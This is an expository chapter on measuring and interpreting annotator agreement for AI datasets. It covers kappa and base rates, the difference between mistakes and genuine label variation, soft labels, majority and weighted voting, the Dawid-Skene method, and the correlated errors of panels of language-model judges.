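When a category is rare, raw agreement mostly measures how often annotators agree that it is absent. Ana and Ben agree on 95% of replies, but when Ana marks a reply as harmful, Ben agrees only half the time.

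Kappa exposes this problem, but it also varies with how common the category is. Take two annotators who are each as good as the one in the earlier medical example, who flagged 90% of answers with an error and 20% of those without. If they make their mistakes independently, their agreement depends on the base rate as follows:

| Share of answers with an error | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
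| 50% | 75% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 68% | 0.03 |

The annotators in the last row are exactly as good as those in the first, but a team that compared kappas from different datasets might conclude that they were careless. Their low kappa is still informative. When only 1% of answers contain an error, nearly all of these annotators' flags are false alarms, so one annotator's flag is a poor predictor of whether the other will flag the same answer.

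Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when a category is rare. Ana and Ben's labels have an AC1 of about 0.94, twice their kappa. Both figures are calculated correctly, so anyone who reports one should also publish the table of counts, from which readers can work out the other. The table can also show that a figure is based on little evidence. Ana and Ben labelled 1,000 replies, but only 75 received a "harmful" label from either of them, and the 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from about 0.35 to 0.60.

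Many researchers nevertheless judge agreement by fixed thresholds. On one popular scale, Ana and Ben's kappa counts as "moderate". In computational linguistics, many people treat 0.8 as good and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.8 to Klaus Krippendorff, who observed in 1980 that in research on the content of texts, correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. That is a reason for caution in studies of correlations, but it doesn't show how much agreement a model's training data needs.

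Reidsma and Carletta tested the threshold on artificial data for which they knew the true labels. They simulated annotators' mistakes, trained a small neural network on the resulting labels, and measured its accuracy against both those labels and the true ones. Random mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, even at low kappas, and its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the simulated annotators' labels. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Testing it against labels with the same fault then overstated its accuracy, in one condition even when kappa was above 0.8.

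A fixed kappa threshold can reject usable labels and accept misleading ones. Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the annotators' disagreements. If Ben marks every reply that mentions medicine and Ana marks almost none of them, a model may learn Ben's habit even if their overall kappa is high.

### Asking the same annotator again

Test-retest agreement compares the labels an annotator gives the same items at two different times. A team can calculate it with the formulas above by treating the two rounds as two annotators. This helps separate an annotator's own inconsistency from differences between people.

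Researchers rarely measure whether annotators give the same answer when they label an item twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found 56 papers that did, out of more than 80,000. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation. Most of the papers that stated the time between the two labels had repeated the items in the same session, when annotators may remember their first answer.

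Abercrombie and colleagues left an interval of two weeks in their own experiment. Sixteen crowdworkers twice labelled 50 items from each of four language datasets, on questions such as whether a post was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. They repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. They therefore contradicted themselves about three quarters as often as they contradicted other people. A team that had compared only different people might have attributed all the disagreement to differences between them. (The researchers had deliberately chosen items that divided earlier annotators, so these figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary items.)

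In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, annotators who saw a pair of responses again after a delay, in reverse order, never changed their rating by more than one point. Different people often disagreed about the same pairs, so the annotators seem to have had fairly steady standards that differed from person to person. Comparing each annotator's consistency over time with the agreement between annotators narrows down the reasons for low agreement, but it can't establish them. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use this comparison to separate differences of opinion from ambiguous items, but their experiment did not confirm that it could.

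Even an expert can label the same text inconsistently. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven plot functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly consistent across the three rounds (kappas from 0.47 to 0.73), but the functions were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised the seven categories. This was one person doing an unusually interpretive task, but it is a good reason to measure agreement on each part of a compound label separately.

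Retesting takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that longer work can make annotators tired and careless, so it usually makes sense to repeat only a sample. High agreement on a retest also needs careful interpretation. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had people and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 score sections of 50 research papers twice. The model's scores were more consistent than the people's, but this doesn't show that they were better.

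### Why agreement does not establish validity

Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) quote a dialogue-labelling manual's description of kappa as used to "assess labelling accuracy". Two people separately giving the same answer suggests that both saw what was there, and so that the answer is probably right, only if they would have been less likely to agree on that answer had it been wrong, and many things can make people agree on a wrong answer.

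Annotators may agree on a wrong label because they all misread the instructions in the same way, or because the instructions themselves are wrong. If the guidelines list any mention of a weapon as a sign of a violent threat, annotators will agree that a museum's page about medieval swords is threatening.

Annotators may also agree because they rely on the same easy cue. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described labelling sentiment from keywords instead of reading carefully. Two people who do this will both call "Great, another delay" positive. James warns that tight deadlines encourage such superficial judgements and may therefore raise agreement, so a team that pays for speed could mistake hurried work for reliable work.

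Annotators may also agree because they discussed an item before labelling it. If Ana persuades Ben that a reply is harmful and both then label it harmful, Ben's label adds little evidence to Ana's. Discussion helps the team find gaps in the guidelines, but annotators should first record their own answers, and the team should calculate agreement from those.

A team can even raise agreement without changing any labels. If it removes the 50 replies on which Ana and Ben disagreed, raw agreement rises from 95% to 100% and kappa from 0.47 to 1. But those 50 are two thirds of the replies that at least one of them thought harmful, so testing a model on the remaining 950 would cover few of the hard cases that occur in use.

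Unanimity among a few annotators may not last when more people label the item. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) includes 12 items from MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The original annotators were unanimous on all 12, but the labels from new annotators varied. The new annotators also explained their answers, and in about 13% of the items, people who understood the text differently chose the same label, which measures of agreement count as a match.

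In the study of GPT-3's medical answers, people agreed on wrong labels. Lay participants called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, so two of them judging the same low-accuracy answer would both call it valid about three times in four. However, some of those answers were doubtful rather than wrong.

A dataset can also contain wrong labels when overall agreement is high. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, is part of SuperGLUE, a widely used test of language understanding. To estimate human performance, SuperGLUE's creators had five crowdworkers answer each of 100 questions, and the majority answer matched the recorded one 89% of the time. But Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found a BoolQ question asking whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The recorded answer was yes, although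 the passage said shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. The 89% figure doesn't identify which recorded answers are wrong, and anyone who treats it as human accuracy will count some correct human answers as mistakes.

### What low agreement can show

When a reply has only one correct label and two annotators label it differently, at least one of them is wrong. If Ana and Ben each label the same 1,000 replies and disagree about 50, at least 50 of their 2,000 labels are wrong, so their average error rate is at least 2.5%. It could be much higher, because they could both be wrong about any of the 950 replies they agree on.

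Annotators with an overall error rate of 2.5% can have a much higher error rate on the rare category, here harmful replies. Suppose they are right wherever they agree. If all 50 disputed replies are harmless, half of each annotator's "harmful" labels are wrong. If all 50 are harmful, each annotator missed a third of the harmful replies. If the 50 are a mix, the annotators made both kinds of mistake.

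Artstein and Poesio therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. In classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, a single label's correlation with its target can't exceed the square root of the label's reliability if errors are random. A reliability of 0.47 would limit the correlation to about 0.69. Combining several people's answers into one label can raise this limit because random errors partly cancel out. If annotators share errors, their agreement overstates reliability and the true limit is lower. None of this applies to personal preferences, where Ana and Ben can differ without either being wrong.

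Low agreement can also help a team decide what to investigate. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement about whether messages contained stigma fell to 39% in a round that introduced a new annotator. Pairwise comparisons showed that the newcomer agreed little with either of the other two. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the others. The team could then compare how the three were applying the definition. But they couldn't tell from the figures who was applying it correctly, because the newcomer might have misunderstood it or might have noticed stigma that the other two had learned to overlook.

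## Telling mistakes from real differences in judgement

A team has to know why its annotators disagree before it can respond usefully. Harvey and colleagues divide the possible causes into five types. The examples below come from an imaginary team that labels posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Source of the problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator skims a long post and misses the insult | Retrain the annotator, give feedback or remove the annotator |
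| Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the answer | Nobody has said whether a quoted slur counts | Rewrite the instructions or change the categories |
| Impossibility: the item lacks the necessary information | "They deserve it" answers a message that the dataset leaves out | Restore the context or drop the item |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | People differ over how cruel a joke has to be | Improve the instructions or change the categories |
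| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator gave the label | A chatbot answers in place of the users whose opinion the team wanted | Exclude those annotators |

Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that managers often treated all disputed labels as errors, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. This is unfair to the annotators, and it doesn't help the team. If the instructions don't mention quoted slurs, new annotators will disagree about them too.

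Other mismatches are harder to notice. Annotators who get extra training on posts that lack context may learn to guess in the same way, so agreement rises even though they know no more about the posts. A team that recruited the wrong people and then recruits more of them will measure the wrong group's opinions more precisely. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes image labellers in Venezuela whose "errors" arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. Telling these workers to be more careful would probably not have helped.

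Annotators may also guess differently about what their labels are for. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbids. Instructions that leave out the purpose of the labels can therefore be ambiguous even if they define every term.

The table's remedy for subjectivity, a stricter rule, suits prescriptive labelling, but in descriptive labelling it would remove the opinions that the team set out to collect. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that such differences are often worth keeping. Human label variation means the differences that remain between careful, competent annotators because more than one reading is defensible. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

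Retests and a "cannot tell" option can help a team find the cause of a disagreement. But retests cannot distinguish an annotator who has settled on her own reading of an unclear rule from one with a firm opinion, because both will give the same labels again. Asking annotators for their reasons can separate these two cases, and researchers have tried this on a task that at first seems to have right answers.

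### Does one sentence follow from another?

In natural language inference, an annotator reads two sentences, assumes that the first is true, and decides whether the second follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. An influential definition from 2006 is based on what people would infer rather than on strict logic. The second sentence follows if someone reading the first would typically infer that it is most likely true. Researchers argued at the time over whether annotators needed precise rules, for instance about how much background knowledge to use. The large datasets that came later mostly left such decisions to the annotators.

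In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement between labellers was just noise. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

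If a sentence pair has one right answer and people miss it by varying amounts, their ratings should form a single peak, which may be broad if the pair is hard. If people understand the pair in different ways, the ratings may form several peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both shapes to most of the ratings for each pair and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. The two shapes did equally well for most pairs, but where they differed, several peaks usually predicted better, so a new group of people would probably split in much the same way. Plank reads the study as finding plausible variation in at least 20% of the pairs. A stable split doesn't prove that both interpretations are reasonable, though, because a common misreading would also form a peak.

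A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, published ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for every item. From two existing datasets they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label. A split like that can be an accident. Even if 90% of people would choose one answer, five of them will divide three to two in its favour about 7% of the time. With 100 labels, the share of people who choose an answer is usually accurate to within ten percentage points, and on most of the items the disagreement persisted. (Because the researchers picked disputed items, this doesn't show how common such disagreement is in the original datasets.)

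More labels give a more precise picture of how opinion divides, but no number of them reveals which answers are mistakes.

### Asking annotators to mark their own work

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences in judgement by asking annotators to review the reasons for their labels. Four annotators (master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author) labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four saw all the reasons for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason.

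For one item, four annotators read a sentence saying that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered "neither", because the sentence gives no upper limit. One said that it followed and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four later rejected, including the person who wrote it. The fourth said that the sentences contradicted each other. This annotator also later rejected their own reason, but two of the other three found it acceptable. "Contradiction" was therefore an error according to the annotator who chose it, but a valid label according to most of the others.

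The 500 items had 878 different labels, counting each label once per item. The annotators' own second judgements removed 129 of them, about one in seven. This raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left an average of 1.5 labels per item. If these figures are roughly right, the same data contains both mistakes and real differences in judgement, and a team that assumes all its disagreement is one or the other will be wrong about a good part of it.

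The method can err in both directions. Annotators could see how many reasons supported each label, so some of them may have abandoned a defensible minority view. Others may have stood by a mistake because they misread the sentence the same way a month later. When the other three annotators judged each label by majority instead, more labels were rejected and alpha reached 0.69. "Neither" was the most contentious answer. Of the 153 reasons for it that failed at least one of the two tests, 92 failed only the peers' vote.

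The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item, so most teams could use it only on a sample. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried to find the errors automatically. GPT-4 did better than the other automatic methods but worse than people, though it is now an old model.

### Dividing disagreement into its parts

Chew and colleagues used the same data to estimate how much of the trouble came from the items and how much from the annotators. The simple form of their model gives each item one true value, μ, to which the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's steady tendencies (ρ) and momentary slips (σ) add errors. To allow for reasonable differences, they give each annotator *i* a separate truth about each item *j*:

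μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

μⱼ is the reading that people share, and δᵢⱼ is the lasting difference between that reading and annotator *i*'s own. The recorded label depends on this personal truth and the same three errors as before, so annotators can still be wrong, but by their own standards.

Chew and colleagues illustrate the difference with remarks that annotators label as offensive or not. Two people may always disagree about "You're being ridiculous" because one has a lower threshold for offence, which is a difference in judgement (δ). Two others may both think sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly misses the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss", which is a mistake (ρ). The two disagreements look identical in a file of labels, and only the annotators' later judgements of their own labels can separate them.

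The researchers therefore defined error in two ways. If annotators shared one truth, a label was wrong when it differed from the item's consensus label, meaning the one whose reasons had won the most approval. If each annotator had an individual truth, a label was wrong when the annotator who gave it later rejected the reason for it. For each definition, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that let the odds of an error vary by item and by annotator. The standard deviations (SDs) in the table measure how much items and annotators differed in their effect on those odds. The percentages follow from the SDs and the baseline odds that Chew and colleagues report.

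| | Shared truth | Individual truths |
|---|---|---|
| SD across items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| SD across annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Chance of an error, typical item and annotator | 18% | 7% |
| The same annotator on an item one SD harder | 32% | 8% |
| The same item with an annotator one SD more error-prone | 23% | 21% |

Errors are concentrated in certain items under a shared truth but in certain people under individual truths, and Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between annotators. The figures don't establish this, because errors under individual truths don't measure disagreement between annotators. If four people agreed about every item but one of them rejected a quarter of his own reasons out of self-doubt, the SD across annotators would still be large. The study also had only four annotators, so one or two unusual people could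 have produced the result.

The shared-truth figures have a different problem. Estimating momentary slips with this model requires repeated labels, but nobody in this dataset labelled an item from scratch twice. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label under two definitions of error and treated the two scores as separate trials. Oddly, the second definition counts a label as correct if it differs from the consensus and its reason makes no sense. The difference between the two trials is therefore not evidence about whether annotators were tired or distracted.

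Chew and colleagues also found that the odds of a shared-truth error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, while features of the text such as sentence length hardly mattered. But they classed an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. When people defend different labels for an item, some of those labels will nearly always differ from the consensus, so part of the link follows from the definition of ambiguity. They accept that the measure describes where errors occur and doesn't explain them.

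They tested the two pictures most directly by looking at who accepted whose reasons. If there is one truth and some items are hard, whether a reason is accepted should depend mainly on the item. If people have their own truths, it should depend more on who wrote the reason and on the pairing of writer and judge, since people who think alike would accept each other's reasons. The estimated standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for writer-judge pairs and 0.13 for writers.

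Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the result is mixed. Items mattered more than pairs or writers, the opposite of what they expected under individual truths. The large figure for judges means that some were stricter than others, which can happen however many readings a sentence has. The pairs provide the best evidence for lasting differences of interpretation, but Chew and colleagues point out that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common must follow from each other. A firmer answer would require many more annotators to label the same items, and to label some of them again.

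### Training on disagreement

A team that has removed the mistakes it can find may still have several defensible labels for an item. The simplest way to keep them is a soft label, which is a probability for each possible answer in place of a single answer. If six of ten annotators call a post offensive, the soft label is 60% offensive and 40% not. Training then adjusts the model's probability *p* of "offensive" to reduce the cross-entropy:

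loss = −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.6. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.67 at that point and 1.85 when *p* is 0.99, so training penalises near-certain predictions about a post that people disagree about. If the team had recorded only "offensive", training would have pushed *p* towards 1.

Soft labels preserve annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions. For the newspaper item, the four original labels give 25% "follows", 50% "neither" and 25% "contradicts", so a model trained on them would learn to assign some probability to an answer that the annotator who gave it no longer supported. Counting only the labels that their own annotators still supported would give 100% "neither". Using the peers' verdicts instead would give two thirds "neither" and one third "contradicts".

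Soft labels also hide who disagreed with whom. A post with a soft label of 50% may have left every annotator unsure or split them into two confident groups. A model can keep this information if it shares most of its structure across annotators but has a separate output to predict each person's labels. This requires a fair number of labels from every annotator, and the model has no output for people who never labelled anything.

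Gordon and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, jury learning, in 2022. Their model predicts how individual annotators would label an item, and the developer chooses the make-up of the jury whose predicted verdict is used. A developer who cares how women see a post can put more women on the jury. The developer must therefore decide openly whose judgement matters, but the method works only if the chosen traits are related to the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite one study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation were individually poor predictors of how people disagreed. In another, race was an important predictor and gender and education weren't, while people's use of social media helped greatly.

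Whether any of this produces better models depends partly on how one scores them. Plank reported in 2022 that training directly on unmerged labels had shown more promise for images than for language, and that evidence was scarce. Most papers on such methods still scored their models against a single label per item. That test gives the same score to a model that assigns "offensive" a probability of 60% and one that assigns it 99%, so it can't measure the main benefit of soft labels.

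The Learning with Disagreements contests offer researchers a common test for such models. The first, in 2021, scored models by cross-entropy, as in the formula above. The second combined cross-entropy with a conventional measure. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), more than 130 groups registered for the second contest and 30 submitted predictions. The third, in 2025, had a wider scope but fewer participants.

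A higher score isn't always an improvement either. Geva and colleagues found in 2019 that models did better on some language tests when they could learn the habits of particular annotators. A developer who is trying to predict opinions wants the model to learn those habits, but if the target is a fact, the model may have learned to copy individual people's mistakes.

### When to keep disagreement

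The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when merging the labels produces an answer that few annotators gave. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled for emotion. Five annotators gave five different answers for the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", including joy, relief, gratitude and admiration. The published label was "approval", the only emotion that two of the five had chosen. Kucharski also found that a model trained on these merged labels predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. At best, the model had learned the researchers' rule for merging labels, so this result doesn't show that it understood emotions better than people.

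Merging labels can also leave out some groups' judgements more often than others'. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. They also object to the common confusion of statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but this doesn't make her prejudiced, and she may have direct experience that the others lack.

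A team that wants to keep real differences in judgement can't remove careless annotators by removing everyone who disagrees with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checks that don't penalise unusual opinions: items that any attentive person would get right, repeated items, and several rounds of qualification tasks. They also recommend limiting how many items one person labels, since otherwise a few prolific annotators can supply most of the views in the data. The team should also state in advance which differences it will accept. For example, a painting of a bird may reasonably be labelled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat".

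How far to preserve annotators' differing views depends on the target. Fleisig and colleagues think that questions about community norms need everyone's views, while tasks that require medical knowledge need people who have it. Plank accepts a single truth where people largely agree, as they do about the capital of Italy. But the test should be whether the right answer depends on who is judging, not whether people agree, because experts can also disagree about a factual target.

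*The Consensus Trap* criticises what it calls the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which statistical models treat legitimate differences of view as faulty readings of a single truth. The criticism is fair for labels about how safe a street feels, but not for labels about matters of fact. Kucharski recalls the livestock competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, where hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The guesses varied widely, but the ox had only one weight, so the differences between them were due to error.

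When the target is a fact, a spread of answers is still worth recording because it is a sign that the item is hard, but it isn't the probability that the fact is true. Suppose three annotators check a medical answer, and each flags 90% of answers that contain an error and 20% of those that don't. Two of them flag it and one doesn't, so the soft label is 67% "error". If 10% of answers contain an error and the three annotators make their mistakes independently, the chance that this answer contains an error is only 22%. A model that learned to reproduce the soft label would overstate the chance of an error about threefold. Converting the votes into a probability requires the annotators' error rates and the base rate, which a soft label doesn't include.

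## Combining several labels into one

Training programs and tests usually take one answer per item, so a team that has collected several labels for an item often has to aggregate them, which means combining them into one label or one probability. The simplest rule is to take the majority's answer. The classic argument for this rule is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

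### Why majorities are often right

Suppose five annotators check whether replies contain a medical error, and each is right 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, all five are right on about 17% of replies, exactly four on about 36%, and exactly three on about 31%, so the majority is right on about 84%. Condorcet showed that the accuracy of such a majority rises towards 100% as the group grows, if each member is right more often than not. If each member is usually wrong, a larger group does worse.

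| Number of annotators | Majority's accuracy if each is right 70% of the time | Majority's accuracy if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The theorem assumes that the question has one right answer. The question of whether a joke is cruel may not have one. More votes then give a more precise count of opinions, and the team may prefer to keep the disagreement in the data. The theorem also assumes that votes are independent given the truth. For example, among replies that contain an error, Ana should be no more likely to miss the error when Ben misses it.

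Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose that half the replies are easy and half are hard, and that each annotator is right about 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. A majority vote of five annotators is right about nearly all the easy replies but only 41% of the hard ones. That is still about 70% overall, so the four extra annotators don't improve accuracy. With 25 annotators, the majority's accuracy falls to 65% because it is wrong about the hard replies more often.

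### Giving better annotators more weight

A majority vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some annotators are much better than others. The likelihood ratio shows how much more a good annotator's vote should count. Suppose a reply is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and an annotator who is right 90% of the time calls it harmful. That label is nine times as probable if the reply is harmful (0.9 ÷ 0.1). When annotators err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add up. Each vote should therefore have the weight

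*w* = log (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the annotator's accuracy. With natural logarithms, an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the first calls a reply harmful and three of the second kind call it harmless, the single vote wins by 2.20 to 1.22. The difference corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that the reply is harmful. Someone who tosses a coin has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so the team should count the opposite of what they say.

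When annotators make one kind of mistake more often than the other, a flag and a pass need weights of different sizes. For the annotator who flags 90% of medical errors and 20% of sound answers, a flag has a weight of 1.50 and a pass has a weight of −2.08, so her pass is stronger evidence than her flag. To get a probability, the team also has to add the logarithm of the starting odds, which is −2.20 when one answer in ten contains an error. Two flags and one pass from three such annotators then give a total of −1.27, which corresponds to the 22% chance of an error in the earlier soft-label example.

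Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, work out when simple majority and weighted votes become reliable as the crowd grows. Suppose good annotators are right 70% of the time and the rest may be wrong every time. A simple majority is then guaranteed to become reliable only if more than about 71% of the annotators are good. The best weighted vote only needs enough annotators whose accuracy differs from a coin toss, because it can reverse the labels of people who are usually wrong. But the team has to know each annotator's accuracy, and it usually lacks the correct answers needed to measure that.

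### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way around this problem. They wanted to recover patients' true responses when the recorded answers differed. Their method estimates the annotators' accuracy and the right answers together, using each estimate to improve the other.

Suppose a third annotator, Cleo, joins Ana and Ben, and the three label 100 new replies, about half of them harmful.

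| Labels | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| Ana disagrees with Ben and Cleo | 11 |
| Ben disagrees with Ana and Cleo | 21 |
| Cleo disagrees with Ana and Ben | 21 |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each annotator is equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies. The calculation starts by treating the majority's answers as correct.

1. **Update the accuracies.** Ana gave the majority's answer on 89 of the 100 replies, so her estimated accuracy is 89%. Ben and Cleo each gave it on 79, so theirs is 79%.
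2. **Update the answers.** These accuracies give odds of 8.1 to 1 in favour of Ana's answer and 3.8 to 1 in favour of each of the others'. When Ben and Cleo outvote Ana, the odds on their side multiply to about 14 to 1, so the chance that Ana is right is 8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 14.2), or 36%.

The method then repeats the first step, using these chances in place of the majority's answers. Ana now gets credit for 36% of the 11 replies on which the others outvoted her, and Ben and Cleo get credit for only 64% of them. Her estimated accuracy becomes 88% and theirs 75%, and the process continues.

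| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when they outvote her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 89% | 72% | 55% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

By the end, the method overturns the majority on all 11 replies, even though nobody has supplied a single right answer. It relies on how often each pair agrees. Ana agrees with Ben on 68 replies and with Cleo on 68, but Ben and Cleo agree on only 58. If their errors are independent, the simplest explanation is that Ana is usually right and that Ben and Cleo each make more mistakes, mostly on different replies.

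One can check this directly. If Ana's accuracy is *a* and Ben's is *b*, and they err independently, then

(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1) = 2 × (rate of agreement) − 1

The right-hand side is 0.36 for Ana and Ben, 0.36 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.16 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.81, so 2*a* − 1 is 0.9 and Ana's accuracy is 95%.

With only two annotators, the team would have one rate of agreement, which isn't enough to find two accuracies. With three, the equations have a second solution, in which 2*a* − 1 is −0.9, Ana is right 5% of the time and the others are right 30% of the time. This solution reverses every inferred answer but fits the labels equally well, so the team has to assume that the annotators are mostly better than chance. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its unknowns. This simple model is identifiable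 with three annotators if none of them is guessing, their errors are independent and the team rules out the reversed solution.

Dawid and Skene's full model also estimates how common each answer is and, for each true answer, how often each annotator gives each wrong one. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) says it was at first unclear when this model was identifiable or whether the updates would converge. Later researchers proved that it can be identified from the joint answers of three annotators at a time. It was still unclear when extensions that give each item its own difficulty are identifiable. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplification of reality that has nonetheless been heavily used in crowdsourcing.

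Dawid and Skene's method works well when its assumptions fit the annotators. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared it with majority vote and with a running reliability score for each annotator. The reliability score barely improved on majority vote, but Dawid and Skene's method recovered the right labels much better, and the best classifier trained on its labels improved too. However, the annotators were simulated, so they would share a misunderstanding only if the programmer gave them one.

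Real annotators may well share a bias. Suppose five people label 100 posts as threatening or harmless, and 20 of the posts mention weapons innocently, like the museum page about medieval swords. Three annotators mark every mention of a weapon as a threat, and the other two read carefully and label every post correctly. The first update gives the three an accuracy of 100% and the careful pair 80%. The second update still counts the three as right about every post, so later rounds change nothing. In fact the three are right 80% of the time and the careful pair 100%. Because the model assumes independent errors, it treats agreement among the three as a sign of skill, and the team ends up with 20 wrong labels and wrong estimates of the annotators' accuracy.

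### How many votes a group is worth

When annotators tend to make mistakes on the same items, their errors are correlated. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how much information this costs. Record each annotator's error on an item as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average of *N* independent errors has a variance 1/*N* as large as a single error's. If every pair of annotators has an error correlation of *r*, the variance is (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) ÷ *N* times as large, which is what one would get from

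*N*ₑ = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent annotators. Ten annotators with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent votes. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3.

This effective number of votes measures how precise the average is, not whether it is right. In the earlier example of easy and hard replies, the annotators' errors have a correlation of about 0.3. The formula therefore counts 25 annotators as about three independent votes, but their majority is less accurate than a single annotator.

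Combining labels can also turn a slight bias in each annotator into a large bias in the result. Suppose a set of borderline posts comes from two groups of users, and each annotator independently marks 45% of the first group's posts as hateful and 55% of the second's. If every post in a group is equally borderline, a majority of 25 annotators will mark about 31% of the first group's posts and 69% of the second's, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to nearly 40. If the two groups' posts are in fact equally hateful, the majority's labels are less fair than a single annotator's. Singer and colleagues show that when annotators lean the same way, the gap can grow roughly with the square root of their number until it reaches its maximum.

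### Panels of model judges

Many developers now ask several language models to judge an output and take a vote. Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on items from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item. The judges' errors on the 1,000 main items had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

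The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of these items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a team would need the right answers to know which judge to pick. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the main items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Unanimous answers from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

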